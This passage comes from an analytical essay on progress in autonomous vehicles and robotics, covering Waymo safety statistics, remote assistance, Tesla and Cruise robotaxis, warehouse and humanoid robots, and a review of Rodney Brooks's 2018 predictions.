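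| Kusano and colleagues, 2024, peer-reviewed | 7.1 million | Crashes reported to police | 55% |
| Insurance claims | 25.3 million | Claims for bodily injury | 92% |
| Insurance claims | 25.3 million | Claims for property damage | 88% |
| Teoh and colleagues, 2026 | not given by Jang | Crashes serious enough to report to police | 68% |

Teoh and colleagues work at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, so their 68% figure is the most independent in the table. It is also lower than most of Waymo's own figures.

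Jang, who is also outside Waymo, found that injury counts make driverless cars look safer than they are, partly because many have no passengers to hurt. In federal crash reports, 52% of the driverless vehicles that crashed were empty. Among the more severe crashes, 28% of those involving driverless cars injured someone, compared with 66% of those involving human drivers. Counting only occupied driverless cars raises the 28% to 44%, which removes about 42% of the gap. Waymo also reports 93% fewer crashes that injure pedestrians and 86% fewer that injure cyclists, which empty seats can't explain.

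Waymo's injury-crash rate was 80% lower than that of human drivers after 7.1 million miles and 82% lower after 271.3 million. The distance had doubled more than five times, and the advantage had barely changed. The methods and the mix of cities differ, so the two percentages aren't strictly comparable, but they show no sign of the crash rate halving every few months.

The software may still have improved, because other drivers cause many of the crashes that remain. Waymo's cars have 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections but only 48% fewer rear-end injury crashes, which now make up almost half of the total. Jang found that in severe rear-end crashes, driverless cars are hit from behind about eight times as often as they hit the vehicle in front. Even a perfect driver would still get hit at red lights. Better driving therefore can't bring Waymo's crash rate down to zero,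 and once the rate is near its minimum, the software could improve a great deal with little effect on it.

Nobody can yet make the same comparison for deaths. *AI vs. Human Drivers* (Schneier, 2025) quotes a study calculating that proving a car's reliability would take hundreds of millions of miles of driving, and sometimes hundreds of billions. At the US average of a little over one death per 100 million miles, human drivers would have had only about three fatal crashes over the total distance Waymo's cars have driven.

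There is much less evidence on Tesla's robotaxis than on Waymo's. Brooks reports that Tesla started in Austin in 2025 with 30 cars, each with an employee in the front passenger seat, and that it had reported at least seven accidents by October. Its chief executive promised 500 cars in the city by the end of the year, then lowered the target to doubling the fleet. Without a mileage figure, we can't calculate an accident rate, and the employees' presence would make any rate hard to compare with Waymo's. The other evidence is METR's estimate that Tesla's driving horizon doubles about every 20 months.

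### Why the last stretch took so long

Human drivers set a very high standard, averaging 265,000 miles between injury crashes, or about 13,000 hours of driving at 20 miles an hour. METR's earlier tasks could reliably measure time horizons on software tasks only up to 16 hours, at a 50% success rate.

Like Moravec's mobile robots, a self-driving car needs many halvings of its failure rate before customers can trust it. Going from a dangerous mistake on one trip in a hundred to one in a million takes about 13 halvings. That would take four years if each halving took 3.6 months, or 22 years if each took 20 months. At the slower rate, the car works well enough for an impressive demonstration more than two decades before it is safe. Executives who saw such demonstrations and promised cars within three years were probably right that the technology was improving quickly, but they underestimated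 how many more halvings it needed.

The remaining mistakes come from situations that engineers didn't expect or that a car encounters too rarely to learn from. Brooks describes one outside his house in San Francisco, where a delivery truck was unloading a nine-foot pallet that stuck out into the road. An empty Waymo coming downhill tried three times to squeeze past, and Brooks stood in front of it each time. He thinks any human driver would have understood that the truck was staying put and would have turned round. Eventually the car left uphill, presumably after a remote worker had told it where to go. A bystander can't explain the problem to a Waymo, just as users couldn't explain theirs to Suchman's photocopier.

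Waymo uses people to handle such cases. In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, Brooks lists three groups: agents who talk to passengers, remote staff who advise the cars, and gig workers who go out to fix simple problems. For about $20, a gig worker will shut a door that a passenger left open.

The California data suggest that remote help is much rarer than the "believed to be every few miles" that Brooks gave in his January scorecard. Hubbard reports 4.9 remote-assistance stops per 1,000 miles, or one every 204 miles, although this count may leave out advice that a car receives without stopping. If the stops occur at random, about 98% of passenger trips of average length would have none. Brooks considers the rate of human intervention the key measure because it determines whether the business can make money. That rate was the same in the second and third quarters of 2026, even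 though collisions of any kind, including the lightest contact, fell from about 10 per million miles to 6.

A distance of 204 miles is also not much longer than the desert course that five vehicles finished in 2005. The desert had no pedestrians, delivery trucks or traffic lights, so the comparison mainly shows that distance is a poor measure of capability unless the setting stays the same. Waymo kept moving its cars to harder places as they improved, and the same software would probably go much further between stops on an empty road.

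Remote help can fall short when many cars need it at once. A power cut on 20 December 2025 turned off traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Waymo's cars could treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes sent a request for remote staff to confirm. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, requests came in faster than staff could answer them, and waiting cars blocked intersections. Waymo said it would give the cars information about power cuts so that they could act more decisively. A human taxi fleet doesn't fail in this way because every car has a driver who can deal with the unexpected.

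Mapping, once a common explanation for slow expansion, seems to matter less now. Briefly's *Waymo Co-CEO outlines path to 1 million weekly trips in 2026* reports that Waymo can sometimes start paid rides within months of mapping a city, but takes much longer where the city or state has no rules for robotaxis. This suggests Lee's 2010 argument about regulators was partly right.

A single serious error can still end a business. Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, was once the leader in San Francisco. In 2023 one of its cars dragged a pedestrian whom a human-driven car had just hit, and Cruise did not fully disclose what had happened. General Motors suspended the service that year and closed it in December 2024.

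### Robots in warehouses, factories and homes

Far more robots work in homes than on roads, but nearly all of them do one simple job. Brooks writes that a company he co-founded has sold 55 million home cleaning robots, almost 14,000 for every car in Waymo's fleet. The number sold is a very poor measure of capability. A robot vacuum cleaner can sell in the millions because a missed patch of floor does little harm, and selling more of the same model would not make robots any better at other chores, such as washing dishes.

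Factory machines can be extremely durable when the job stays the same. Rethink Robotics, another of Brooks's companies, sold thousands of robots with a human-like upper body between 2012 and 2018. One of them, in an Oregon factory, ran for 35,236 hours, or four years of running time, before it shut down in late 2025. That durability doesn't show an ability to handle new situations.

Warehouses offer better evidence of improving skill. Brooks, usually a sceptic, says that suction grippers have become much better over the past eight years at picking objects from jumbled piles, both in laboratories and in commercial use. They now do this far better than any jointed robot hand. His current company, Robust.AI, supplies wheeled robots to warehouses and factories across North America, and he says they need no remote operators. Workers redirect a robot by grabbing and pushing it. Engineers can therefore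 avoid some of the difficulty of situated action by relying on the judgment of people nearby.

Walking humanoids had a much weaker record at the start of 2026. Brooks wrote in January that none had demonstrated practical work, that their grasping was too slow to be useful, and that their batteries lasted minutes. He also said that companies showed videos of robots handling objects on their own, but had a person control the robot remotely in every such live demonstration. The companies' plans for robots in customers' homes also relied on remote operators.

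Brooks competes with these companies for customers and investors, but some of their managers agree with him. He quotes a Wall Street Journal story from December 2025 in which Pras Velagapudi, chief technology officer of the humanoid maker Agility Robotics, said the company was still working out how to make a humanoid "that does useful work". Generalist AI's results in April may already have made the criticism of slow, clumsy grasping out of date for robots in general, but they don't document commercial use.

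Apparently autonomous delivery robots on pavements can still need a lot of human labour. Brooks counts at least three people for every food delivery: one who loads the robot, the customer who unloads it, and a remote operator who can take over.

### Brooks's scorecard

On 1 January 2018 Brooks published a list of dated predictions and promised to review them every year until 2050. For most, he wrote that something would happen "no earlier than" a given year. The table shows some of the predictions that involve physical skill.

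| Prediction from 2018 | No earlier than | Record so far |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless taxis in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities | 2028 | Waymo in 14 cities, November 2026 |
| Driverless taxis with free choice of pick-up point in one major city | 2032 | A close equivalent in San Francisco by January 2025, with remote help |
| Laboratory robot that can get around almost any US home, steps included | 2026 | None by mid-2026 |
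| Robots in use that carry a parcel from a van to inside the front door | 2028 | No plausible demonstration |
| Robot that gives elderly people physical help with several tasks | 2028 | No reliable demonstration of even one |

Brooks concludes that he predicted well and was, if anything, too optimistic. For example, he had hoped for a laboratory demonstration of parcel delivery by 2025. In 2018 he also expected conversational agents with long-term memory to be in use by 2025, and in January he scored that prediction as a miss.

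His worst miss in the other direction is the San Francisco taxi service, which arrived about seven years before 2032, the earliest date he had thought possible. He doesn't fully concede this, because the cars have remote help and don't always stop exactly where a passenger wants. He is right that companies had promised cars without helpers, but most passengers would say they had taken a driverless taxi.

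The form of Brooks's predictions also favours him. "No earlier than 2028" is correct if the event happens in 2028, in 2060 or never, so a long run of correct predictions shows that the optimists were wrong but not how fast robots are improving. Brooks has already marked the 50-city prediction as correct, reasoning that Waymo would have to grow from ten cities to 50 during 2027. Waymo has since reached 14. If it keeps growing at this year's pace, from five cities to 14 in ten months, it would reach 50 around the end of 2027, so the prediction is much less certain than he suggests.

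Brooks also admits he failed to foresee the growth of SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket, whose launches have increased by 38% a year for eight years. He calls that a very high rate for any complex technology. At that rate, launches double every 26 months. Waymo's rides doubled four times as fast between 2024 and 2026, so physical services can expand very quickly once the machines work.

The record for driving best fits a slower rate of improvement. Self-driving cars have covered 271 million miles with far fewer injuries than human drivers cause, so a ceiling below ordinary city driving is no longer plausible. A simple lag doesn't fit well, because METR's time horizon for software tasks rose from two seconds to about two hours in six years, while cars took nearly two decades to get from a mock town to 14 real cities and still need remote help. However, companies spent part of that time building fleets,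 raising money and waiting for permits, and most of it came before current AI methods, so driving may be improving faster now than its history suggests.

The record for home robots doesn't show whether they face a lag, a slower rate of progress or a ceiling. A robot that can't yet climb a single step or help someone out of bed is at such an early stage that all three would look the same. Self-driving cars were in much the same position in 2004, when the best vehicle in the world drove seven miles.
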